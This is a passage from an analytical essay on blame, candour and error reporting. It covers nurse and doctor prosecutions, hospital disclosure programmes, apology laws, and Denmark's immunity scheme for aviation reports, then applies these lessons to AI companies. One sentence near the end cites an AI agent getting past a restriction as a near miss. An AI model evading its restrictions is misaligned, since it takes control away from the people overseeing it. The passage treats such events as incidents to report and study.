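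The trial gave the family and the public sworn testimony about the death, which the settlement had not. But the inspectors had published most of the facts before anyone charged Vaught, so those facts could come out without a prosecution. In 2026 the settlement still prevented the family from speaking publicly, according to The Star's *She made a fatal medical mistake* (2026). The settlement does not bind Vaught, who now gives talks on hospital safety.

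### Testing Vaught's conduct

Whether a peer would have done the same, as Reason's substitution test asks, depends on which of Vaught's acts is in question.

Many of her colleagues would probably have used the override too. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even for a bag of fluids. Vanderbilt's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, countered that technicians had fixed the faults weeks before. The timing also supported the prosecution's case, because the pharmacist had approved Versed ten minutes before the override and a search for its generic name would have found it. But a nurse used to overriding would have had little reason to suspect that this search had failed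 because she used the brand name.

Taking the first drug under "VE" is an ordinary slip, and the search screen made it more likely. But most intensive-care nurses would probably have read the name on the vial at least once while mixing a drug that came as a powder when it should have been a liquid. Vaught said that she had been "complacent" and "distracted". Nurses protesting outside her sentencing often said that it could have been them. Nurses who travel to a protest are a poor sample of the profession, but they are the peers Reason would have reviewers ask.

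Nobody showed that Vaught knew she was endangering Murphey. Strianse argued that she could not have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she sincerely believed she had the right drug, and her acquittal of reckless homicide suggests that the jury agreed. Marx would presumably call the override at-risk behaviour and the mix-up human error. But criminal negligence, a lower standard than recklessness in Tennessee, covers a person who should have noticed a grave risk and did not. Tennessee could therefore punish Vaught for conduct that most versions of just culture would protect.

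### The death of Jack Adcock

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011 with vomiting, diarrhoea and difficulty breathing. Bawa-Garba, a trainee in paediatrics, took charge of his care in the Children's Assessment Unit. She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018).

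She diagnosed a stomach infection with dehydration and gave him fluids, and he seemed to improve. But he had pneumonia and was developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. An X-ray available from around midday showed the pneumonia, but she did not look at it until about three o'clock, and Jack did not get antibiotics until roughly an hour later. His heart stopped that evening. Bawa-Garba briefly halted the resuscitation because she mistook him for another child who was not to be resuscitated. The interruption did not change the outcome, and Jack died that night.

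The hospital had put her in a difficult position. The consultant who should have supervised her was teaching in another city until late afternoon. She was covering for absent colleagues on a unit that was short of nurses. A computer failure delayed Jack's blood results for hours. When the consultant returned, she told him some of the results, but he did not examine the boy and she did not ask him to.

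Prosecutors argued that these conditions did not excuse her. An early blood test had shown that Jack was dangerously ill, and they said that any competent doctor of her grade would have suspected a serious infection, checked the X-ray and called for senior help. The judge told jurors to convict only if her conduct had been "truly exceptionally bad". They had heard about the staffing and the computers, and in November 2015 they convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter by ten votes to two. Barrister Jeremy Hyam recounts in *General Medical Council v. Dr Bawa Garba, Divisional Court, 25 January 2018* (2018) that she received a two-year suspended sentence and that the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal a year later. The jury also convicted Isabel Amaro, an agency nurse who had cared for Jack.

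A medical tribunal then had to decide whether Bawa-Garba could remain a doctor. In June 2017 it suspended her for 12 months, relying heavily on the hospital's systemic failings, according to *GMC v Dr Bawa-Garba*, a legal case note. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off the medical register because it thought the tribunal had not respected the jury's verdict on how bad her failings were (*GMC v Bawa-Garba*, 2018). In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension, reasoning that the jury had decided her guilt for what happened on one day, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect patients and public confidence in future and could consider the state of the hospital in doing so (*Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*, 2018). Another tribunal later let her return to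 work under conditions.

Jack's mother, Nicola Adcock, had wanted Bawa-Garba struck off and condemned the reversal. Doctors conducted much of the public debate, which was mostly about what could happen to them. The parents could point out that the jury had heard the full account of the hospital's failings, and that ten of the twelve jurors still found their son's treatment criminally bad.

The substitution test is hard to apply here because the result depends on which substitute is chosen. A rested registrar with a consultant nearby would probably have read the X-ray sooner. The fair comparison is with a doctor just back from long leave, doing several people's work without the blood results, and many British doctors said they could have made the same mistakes. The prosecution's experts thought that even under pressure a competent registrar would have recognised how ill Jack was. As for recklessness,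 English law did not require prosecutors to show that Bawa-Garba knew she was putting Jack at risk, and Vaught could also be guilty without such knowledge.

### The disputed reflections

Many British doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's written reflections to convict her. Trainee doctors have to keep an e-portfolio, an online record in which they write candidly about their cases and what they would do differently. If prosecutors could use these entries, trainees who wrote honestly about their mistakes would be producing evidence against themselves.

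Prosecutors did not use her e-portfolio. The Medical Protection Society, which defended her, said reports that they had used it were wrong, according to Pulse's *E-portfolio was not used against Dr Bawa-Garba in court, claims defence body*. Andrew Thomas, who led the prosecution, told Pulse that the document "did not feature at all" in the trial and that nobody could have questioned her about it.

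Another record of her reflections did get into the trial papers. After Jack's death, a consultant discussed the case with her in a hospital canteen and wrote notes on a training form. The hospital used the notes in its investigation, and the consultant later became a prosecution witness, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *The role of reflection in the post Bawa-Garba era* (2018), a blog post by one of the sources for the original press story. The unsigned form went to the court as an attachment to the consultant's evidence, but the jury did not consider it, according to NHS England's *ROAN information sheet 12*. Medical Protection (2018) reported that the court also treated reflections as irrelevant to the facts and said that remarks written after the event should carry no weight.

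The reflections therefore seem to have played no part in the verdict. But the doctors' fear had some basis, because notes of a training conversation had ended up in a criminal case. The GMC itself argued that reflective statements should have legal privilege, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors’ reflective statements should be legally privileged, General Medical Council says*.

### Whether clinicians reported fewer errors

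After Vaught's conviction, the American Nurses Association warned of a precedent that would criminalise "the honest reporting of mistakes". Janie Harvey Garner, founder of a nurses' group with more than 600,000 members, said people could no longer trust health workers to tell the truth. More than 200,000 people signed a petition for clemency, according to The Daily Beast's *Nurse RaDonda Vaught Spared Jail Over Fatal Drug Error*.

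These figures measure alarm, but they don't show whether clinicians stopped reporting errors. The association and Garner were making predictions, and people who signed a petition might still report their next error. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, came closer to describing a change in behaviour. She told KFF Health News that she would no longer override a cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if it delayed a patient's care. But this was an intention about overrides, and she might report her errors as before. Her patients might be safer or might wait longer for urgent drugs.

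A survey could show how many clinicians share such intentions, but the angriest may be the most likely to respond, and people do not always do what they plan. A better test would compare the number of reports hospitals received before and after each verdict with the numbers in places where the case attracted little attention. Even then, a fall in reports might mean that clinicians made fewer errors. If hospitals hear of as few major errors as Leape estimated, even a large change in candour might barely change the number of reports. It is plausible that these two prosecutions reduced reporting, but the warnings do not establish that they did.

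Clinicians can also draw mixed lessons about candour from the cases. Prosecutors played jurors a recording of Vaught telling investigators that she had "probably just killed a patient". But they also had the cabinet's electronic record and the used vial, so keeping quiet might not have prevented her conviction. Her remorse, which the judge found credible, probably helped her at sentencing. A nurse whose error left no such evidence might reasonably conclude that silence is safer.

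### Wachter and Pronovost's case for penalties

Someone can oppose these prosecutions and still support some punishment. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American physicians prominent in patient safety, argued for limited penalties in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They accepted that most errors are slips by competent people and that blame does nothing to prevent them. But they objected that hospitals also excused clinicians who knew a safety rule, could easily follow it and repeatedly chose not to.

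Wachter and Pronovost's main example was hand hygiene. Every clinician knows that clean hands prevent infections, and many hospitals had installed dispensers and run campaigns, yet staff still often failed to clean their hands. Wachter and Pronovost thought faulty systems were no longer the main cause. They proposed that a doctor or nurse who kept failing to clean their hands, after counselling and a warning, should lose the right to treat patients for a week. A hospital would first have to make the rule easy to follow, explain it, check compliance fairly and announce the penalty in advance.

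Dekker's objection to punishing people before fixing their workload applies here too. A nurse with too many patients may skip hand-washing for lack of time, and an audit records only the omission. Punishment may also depend on rank, since nurses are easier to suspend than surgeons who bring in revenue. Wachter and Pronovost's preconditions partly answer these objections, but someone has to certify that the system is now good enough, and in most hospitals that will be one of the managers who run it.

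Their scheme would still have treated Vaught very differently than the court did. She had used an override that, by her account, her managers encouraged, and nobody had warned her to stop. Under the scheme, she would have received counselling, as would any nurse who did the same but picked the right drug. A nurse who kept using overrides after two warnings would have faced suspension, even if no patient was harmed.

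## Hospitals that admit errors and pay for them

Vanderbilt paid Charlene Murphey's family, but the settlement barred them from discussing her death in public. Some American hospitals instead investigate an injury as soon as they learn of it, tell the patient what they found, and offer money if poor care caused the harm. Researchers call these schemes communication-and-resolution programmes. One of the first and best known began at the University of Michigan in 2001.

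### How the Michigan programme works

Before 2001, the university's health system usually gave a new claim to a defence lawyer, and a committee later advised whether to settle or go to trial. A case now starts with a report from a staff member, the patient, a relative or a lawyer. Risk managers with clinical backgrounds investigate, and specialists in the relevant field review the care. Staff then explain the conclusions to the patient, who can bring a lawyer.

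If the care fell short, the hospital apologises, and it negotiates compensation if the poor care caused an injury. If the care was reasonable, staff explain why, and the hospital fights any lawsuit. Either way, it looks for changes that might prevent a similar injury or complaint. State law requires patients to give six months' notice before they sue, and the hospital uses that time to investigate and talk to them.

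The hospital does go to court. The University of Michigan Health System's *Michigan Model* reports that the hospital took seven cases to trial in the programme's first year or so, winning six and losing the seventh for $150,000. The seven cases cost about $470,000 including legal fees, while settling them all beforehand would have cost at least $2.5 million. When the hospital refuses to pay a weak claim, patients' lawyers may also find its denial more believable because they know that it admits fault in other cases.

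The university employs nearly all its doctors and insures them through its own company, so it can usually settle in its own name. Michigan's doctors therefore rarely appear in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal file of malpractice payments made for named doctors, though the hospital still keeps a claims history for each of them. This is close to Marx's division, in which the organisation is accountable for the harm and clinicians are accountable for their choices. The arrangement would be harder to copy at a hospital whose doctors have their own insurers, since those doctors might refuse a settlement that put their names on file.

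### What happened to claims and costs

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied 1,131 claims that reached the health system between 1995 and 2007.

| Measure | Before the programme | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
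| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

The fall in new claims came mainly from lawsuits. The rate of claims that patients settled or dropped without suing did not change significantly.

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue. The study's monthly averages imply that nearly nine-tenths of this saving came from paying patients less and only about a tenth from lower legal bills. Safer care could explain the lower payments, but so could injured patients accepting less money or never asking for any, and the study can't separate these explanations. The hospital's records did not show whether a claim began with the patient or with the hospital's own disclosure, so it is impossible to tell from them how often the hospital volunteered an error the patient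 had not suspected.

The study also had no comparison hospital. Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the study, was the health system's chief risk officer. However, the health system's costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below its own actuaries' forecast. Kachalia and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that a hospital can admit errors and offer payment without raising its costs. Their evidence supports this better than it supports the idea that honesty reduced lawsuits.

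They also counted incident reports from staff, a kind of evidence missing from the argument over Vaught's conviction. Reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though staff knew that a report could lead to a disclosure. But reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, before the programme existed, and the hospital also gave staff an easy online form. The programme evidently did not scare staff out of reporting, though it may not have caused much of the increase.

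### Massachusetts and other states

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) covers a similar programme from 2013 to 2015. The programme handled 989 events at six hospitals, according to Healio (2017). About 91% did not qualify for compensation, so staff spent most of their effort explaining the events. The median payment was $75,000, and only 5% of events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit.

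Stanford Medicine's *In patient injury cases offering apology does not lead to lawsuit increase* (2017) compares that $75,000 with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits in 2015. The comparison is not very informative, because people who go through a trial probably have worse injuries than people who settle early.

A year later, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) provided a stronger test by comparing Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the programme with similar ones that had not. Trends in new claims and defence costs were better at some of the adopting hospitals than at the comparison hospitals, and worse at none. Other outcomes did not change significantly. The benefit looks smaller than it did in Michigan, where there was no comparison group.

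Erlanger Health System in Tennessee had stronger results. Its annual claims fell by 66%, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that 43% of the errors Erlanger explained to patients ended with an apology alone, although 60% of those patients had lawyers.

Hospitals do not always keep the promise to pay. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, evaluated a programme at five New York hospitals, where 20 of 125 cases turned into claims or lawsuits. Substandard care had caused the harm in 11 of those 20, but the hospital had offered compensation in only three of those 11. In the other eight, the patients had presumably heard an explanation but still had to seek compensation through a claim or lawsuit.

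The hospital also judges its own care and makes the first offer, and a patient without a lawyer may not know what an injury is worth. Michigan partly addresses this problem by being willing to meet patients' lawyers. UW Medicine reports that a greater share of each settlement goes to the patient under these programmes, so the lawyers benefit less. Patients interviewed at three hospitals tended to be satisfied, according to AJMC's *Study finds patients satisfied with communication and resolution programs*, but the researchers interviewed only 40 people, some of them hospital staff.

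Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), who support these programmes, write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that commitment to the general idea is high but few organisations carry it out reliably. The federal agency that runs Medicare now requires hospitals to state whether they have such a programme.

### Laws that protect only the apology

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have tried a cheaper approach, passing laws that stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less.

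McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested the effect of state apology laws in *Sorry Is Never Enough* (2019), using a national insurer's records for about 90% of the doctors in one specialty over eight years. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly operated. For the others, claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits in states with an apology law, and payouts more than doubled, according to Vanderbilt University's summary on Newswise.

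The researchers think the difference lies in what patients already know. A patient with a sponge left inside them can see that the surgeon made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse can't easily tell a missed symptom from bad luck until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can now look for other evidence. An apology by itself leaves the patient with the same medical bills and lost wages, and suing may be the only way to recover them. A Michigan patient who learns of an error gets an offer of compensation at about the same time.

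In *The Failure of "Sorry"*, McMichael (2018) points out that hospitals with programmes also train staff in how to apologise, whereas a state law gives doctors no guidance. He draws on work by the legal scholar Erin O'Hara O'Connor, who found that an effective apology identifies the wrong, expresses remorse, promises not to repeat it and offers some repair. Most state apology laws don't protect all of these elements. By McMichael's count, only five states clearly protect an admission of fault, and the rest protect expressions of sympathy. In Ohio, even judges disagreed about what a doctor could safely admit. A surgeon who had nicked an artery told the family that he took full responsibility, and an appeals court let them use the statement against him. The state's supreme court later read the same law as protecting admissions of fault.

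In contrast, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites Ho and Liu's finding that malpractice payments were $32,342, or 13%, lower in states with apology laws. Ho and Liu used the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records only claims that ended in a payment, so they could not see how many patients sued and got nothing. McMichael and his colleagues could see those cases, but only in one specialty. Both studies compare states rather than individual doctors who did or did not apologise. At Erlanger, an apology without money was sometimes enough, at least when it came with an investigation and an explanation. It is reasonably clear that apology laws do not reproduce Michigan's results, but less clear that they make things worse.

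### What patients still cannot see

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, a federal law that President Bush signed in July 2005, protects a different kind of candour, between hospitals and safety experts. Hospitals can voluntarily report errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which pool the reports and advise on how to avoid the same hazards. Material that a hospital prepares for these reports becomes "patient safety work product", which is confidential and legally privileged. The Act penalises improper disclosure (Mondaq, 2005). The detailed rule took effect in January 2009, according to *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services.

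The reasoning resembles Allspaw's. HHS explains that providers will report and examine more events if doing so does not increase their risk of liability. But the law also shuts out the patients whose injuries the reports describe. Although patients can get their medical records and, if they sue, question staff under oath, they normally cannot see the hospital's protected analysis of why the error happened, which may be the best explanation anyone has written.

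The Act's protection has exceptions for some criminal proceedings and for material that does not describe or assess an identifiable provider, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. A prosecutor may therefore get a document that an injured patient suing for damages cannot. In 2016 the health department narrowed what hospitals could classify as protected and told them to be more open about patient records, Healthcare Dive reported.

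Michigan's experience casts some doubt on the idea that staff need secrecy to report errors. The hospital connected its internal reporting system directly to a programme that tells patients about errors, and reports went up. Its staff may have cared more about whether they would suffer personally than about whether the patient would find out. If so, a hospital could protect its staff from punishment and still tell patients what the investigation found.

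Since 2014, a statutory duty of candour has required hospitals in England to tell patients about serious safety incidents, give them a truthful account, apologise and follow up in writing. It does not require hospitals to offer money. In the United States, the main hospital accreditor has required hospitals to disclose unexpected outcomes since 2001, according to *The power and pain of words*, but this is a condition of accreditation, not a national law.

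A legal duty to disclose errors covers hospitals that would never do so voluntarily, though it can't make them sincere. Benjamin and Gallagher cite a study of a similar law in the Australian state of Victoria. The law helped make disclosure more reliable but was hard to apply to complicated cases. They worry that hospitals under such a law will meet its formal requirements without changing how they treat people. That risk seems worth taking where hospitals would otherwise stay silent, but an English patient who needs money must still make a claim.

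### Weak remedies

Most harmed patients want to know that the same thing will not happen to someone else, which is the promise hospitals find hardest to keep. Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* reports experts' warnings that nobody has yet shown a link between these programmes and safer care. The 2024 review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* covered 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, none of which measured deaths or illness among patients.

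Part of the trouble is that hospitals' root cause analyses often recommend weak remedies. Safety specialists call a remedy strong if it changes equipment or software to make the error difficult, and weak if it relies on people to remember or try harder. Removing a dangerous drug from a cabinet's override list is a much stronger remedy than telling nurses to read labels. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one American academic hospital and found that training was the most common remedy and that the same types of event kept recurring. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) graded the recommendations from 227 analyses in Victoria, Australia, and rated nearly half of them weak and fewer than a tenth strong.

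Retraining is cheap, quick and easy to record as finished, and it rarely requires a manager to confront anyone powerful. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the last point with an invented case. A surgical team leaves a sponge inside a patient after wrongly recording that every sponge was accounted for. The hospital admits the error and promises to review its counting policy, retrain the nurses and audit their counts for six months. The patient then mentions that the surgeon has blamed incompetent nurses.

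The hospital's leaders investigate again and find that both members of the nursing team were experienced. The surgeon had interrupted their count, made a nurse hold a phone to his ear while he closed the wound, and refused her request for a minute to count again. Staff had reported him before without result, and his department chair still defended him as skilled and productive. The leaders order a review of his practice and health, and they find three earlier cases involving him in old files.

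The case is fictional, so it shows only how such a failure could happen. But it counters a common defence of system-based review, that a clinician who meant no harm should not be the focus. The surgeon's conduct and the chair's tolerance of it were both among the causes. Retraining the nurses would have fixed neither cause, and the hospital would have unknowingly broken its promise to the patient.

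## Denmark's protection for air traffic controllers who report errors

In 2001 Denmark's parliament protected pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff from state punishment for most mistakes they reported themselves. Danish aviation has counts of error reports from before and after the change, so it offers a better test of how punishment affects reporting than the warnings that followed RaDonda Vaught's conviction.

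### Why Denmark changed its law

Danish pilots already sent the aviation authority reports of irregular flights, but no law kept those reports secret. In autumn 1997 journalists obtained one airline's reports under the freedom of information act. According to the notes to the later bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), pilots at Danish airlines sent 356 reports in 1996, 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999. The authority attributed the whole fall to fear of publicity, but some of it had apparently started before the journalists obtained any reports. Pilots sent only 205 reports in all of 1997, when at the 1996 rate they would have sent about 237 by the end of August.

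Controllers were also not reporting some losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes this problem, drawing on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by GAIN, an international aviation safety network. A parliamentary committee took up the matter. Parliament approved the new law unanimously, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the aviation authority.

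### What the law promised

The law, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), let the transport minister require reports of irregularities that matter to flight safety but have caused neither an accident nor a concrete danger of one. Examples include an aircraft straying from its assigned height or a misunderstanding between a pilot and a controller. Those who must report include pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and airports. Under the detailed rules, Statens Luftfartsvæsen's *Bestemmelse om obligatorisk indberetning af flyvesikkerhedsmæssige begivenheder* (2009), they must report an event within 72 hours of noticing it and can be fined if they don't.

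In return, the state may not punish people under aviation law for an event they have reported themselves. Someone else's report doesn't protect them, so if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has to report it too. Either can report first, as long as both meet the deadline.

The freedom of information act no longer applies to the reports, and an official who leaks one commits a crime. The authority had considered releasing copies without names. But Danish aviation was so small that an aircraft type or a route could reveal the airline, and without those details the reports would have been of little use to analysts. Parliament added a duty to publish findings from the reports, so the public gets an anonymised summary, normally once a year.

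The immunity has exceptions, such as working drunk or flying without a valid licence. Accounts differ on whether it covers gross negligence. SKYbrary states that it does not. The notes to the bill say that it covers even deliberate or grossly negligent breaches if they caused no accident or danger of one, and the law as passed contains no exception for them. Naviair's confidentiality is narrower, because its investigators will give managers a reporter's name in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. Naviair may then retrain controllers or take them off duty. It does not regard this as punishment, although a controller who loses a job might.

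Protection under the Danish law therefore depends heavily on the outcome, although Marx thought the outcome should not affect discipline at all. A deliberate breach that endangered nobody could go unpunished, but an honest slip that nearly caused a collision was not protected and had to go to the accident investigation board. The bill's drafters protected the smaller events because usually only the person responsible knows about them, so the authority would never hear of them otherwise.

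### Reports before and after

Controllers sent 980 reports in the first year, according to GAIN. Between 40 and 50 of these were about losses of separation, roughly three times the 15 reported the year before. GAIN also compares the full 980 with 15 the year before, which is misleading because it gives the same 15 as the number for losses of separation alone.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes a rise of more than 75% in reports about flight operations. The Danish aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 69% concerned flight operations and 24% air traffic control. That makes roughly 2,500 flight reports, 18 times the 139 that pilots sent in 1999. The difference is far larger than 75%, so the older series must have counted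 something narrower. Total reports stayed near the 2002 level, averaging about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

These increases fit the claim that protection from punishment brings more disclosure, but Denmark changed several other things at the same time. Reporting became compulsory, four forms replaced more than 20, and the authority issued lists of what to report. Naviair briefed its controllers, let them report from any computer, and set up an investigation department that told them what it had found. The secrecy may also have mattered more than the immunity. The government expected most reported offences to carry fines of only 1,500 to 3,000 kroner, and blamed the earlier fall in reports on publicity.

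*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* makes the stronger claim that every reporting system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports. Its evidence includes Nørbjerg's work, so it is not fully independent confirmation. A Dutch case bears more directly on punishment. After prosecutors charged three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's airport, reporting at the country's air traffic control agency suffered, according to Flight International.

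### What a rise in reports means

An increase in reports may mean that staff are making more mistakes or that they are hiding fewer. Paul Wilson, a manager at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, told FlightGlobal that probably more than ten incidents went unreported for each one that a controller reported. If Wilson was right, reports could triple even if aircraft came too close to each other no more often than before. Switzerland's civil aviation office, BAZL, received 25% more reports of separation infringements per 10,000 aircraft movements in 2024 than in 2023, but the reported infringements were less severe on average.

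The Danish reports showed that aircraft were at risk of entering runways without permission, so the authority ran a campaign about it in autumn 2002. According to Christensen, there were 23 of these incursions in private flying in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the rise in 2003 by teaching pilots to recognise and report incursions. The later fall is encouraging, since the campaign had given pilots more reason to report. But the problem was mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a change in traffic there could also explain the fall. Serious accidents are too rare in a country of Denmark's size for a few years' figures to show whether the law prevented any.

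Amy Edmondson ran into the same difficulty in hospitals. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she surveyed staff in eight units of two American hospitals about their managers and teams, and compared the answers with six months of data on medication errors. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their units had higher recorded error rates. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. He ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units probably recorded more errors because their staff were more willing to talk about them, not because they were more careless.

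Eight units are a very small sample, and nobody could count the errors that staff had hidden. The study also did not test legal immunity. The units differed in how nurse managers reacted to mistakes, which a law like Denmark's can do little to change.

### The American reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976 and relies on voluntary reports.

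The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but the space agency NASA receives the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party. NASA has no power to suspend a pilot's licence, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA can still avoid a penalty. NASA lists the conditions for this waiver:

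- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days.

NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and the agency forwards reports of them with the names attached. The American scheme gives people longer to report than Denmark's, but it excludes deliberate violations and people with a recent record of violations.

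### Separating investigation from blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. A 2010 EU regulation requires each member state to have a permanent, independent investigation authority. Prosecutors and courts can still hold separate proceedings. The rules restrict their access to what witnesses told the safety investigators, but a state may release those statements if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

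In 2003 the EU adopted a directive that required every member state to have a reporting system much like Denmark's. The regulation that replaced it (EU, 2014) protects staff from their employers as well as the state, but does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Denmark's parliament, Folketinget, rewrote the Danish provisions in its 2020–21 session to fit the regulation.

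An air crash can lead to both a criminal trial and a safety report that blames nobody, but after a software failure, the company's postmortem may be the only detailed account outsiders get.

### A model of the decision to report

A simple model helps to explain why Denmark combined immunity, secrecy and a penalty for silence. Suppose that a controller lets two aircraft come slightly too close, and nobody else seems to have noticed. A controller who considers only the personal cost will report the mistake if

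R < p × C

where R is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers a hidden mistake, and C is the cost of being caught hiding it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers in arbitrary units, a controller who reports a mistake loses 40: 20 from the punishment, 15 from the publicity and 5 from the paperwork. A controller who hides it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing 200. The expected loss from hiding the mistake is only 10, so the controller says nothing.

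| Arrangement | R | p | C | p × C | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 5% | 200 | 10 | Hide |
| Immunity | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 | Hide |
| Immunity and secrecy | 5 | 5% | 200 | 10 | Report |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | 40 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Report |
| Better detection | 40 | 25% | 200 | 50 | Report |
| Immunity and secrecy, but poor detection | 5 | 1% | 200 | 2 | Hide |

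Immunity alone is not enough in this example, and the Danish authority likewise believed it needed both immunity and secrecy to get enough reports. The immunity also has to depend on reporting, because an amnesty for everyone would reduce the penalty for people who are caught without having reported as well as for those who report.

A much heavier penalty for hiding mistakes also works in the table, but it could discourage late reports. A controller who misses the 72-hour deadline loses immunity, and a heavier penalty gives that controller more reason never to report. Better detection doesn't have this drawback. Radar recordings help, and so does the rule that a pilot's report protects only the pilot, because a controller can't be sure that the pilot will keep quiet.

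Authorities gain little by offering immunity for reports of a collision between aircraft, because they would almost certainly learn of it anyway. If an error is very unlikely to be discovered, even generous protection may not persuade a controller to report it. Reporting then depends on factors outside the model, such as conscience, professional pride and whether earlier reports led to any repairs.

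### What AI companies lack

Denmark could offer controllers immunity because the threat of punishment came from the state. Its aviation authority licensed the staff, received their reports and could order changes. AI engineers generally need no licence and have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so a promise of immunity from the state would mean less to them. Their company also has reasons to stay silent, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, which would remain even if a regulator waived its fines. Some governments now require AI companies to report certain serious incidents, but this does little if nobody outside the company is likely to notice a failure to report.

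Errors are also harder to detect in AI than in aviation. A pilot and a controller often see the same mistake, and they work for different organisations. When an AI system fails inside a company, that company may hold all the records and employ all the witnesses. Most of the AI industry also has no permanent accident investigators like aviation's, though transport investigators can examine crashes of self-driving cars.

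Aviation's small size is a less important difference. Denmark had a little over 6,000 licences in 2003, and their holders worked from common lists of reportable events, whereas AI engineers have no such lists. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so removing a company's name from a report might conceal its identity no better than it would have in Denmark. An AI reporting scheme might therefore need similar secrecy, which would keep the individual reports from the public.

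The Danish law is a good model for handling near misses, such as when an AI agent gets past a restriction but does no damage. Its immunity did not cover accidents, so it offers much less support for a company that wants to shield its staff, or itself, from punishment after hurting someone.

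## Two self-driving car collisions: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes and some road accidents, examined the collision. Like aviation investigators working under Annex 13, the NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors later charged the car's test driver. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. The taxi had no driver to charge, and the most prominent people to lose their jobs were executives.

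### The last six seconds in Tempe

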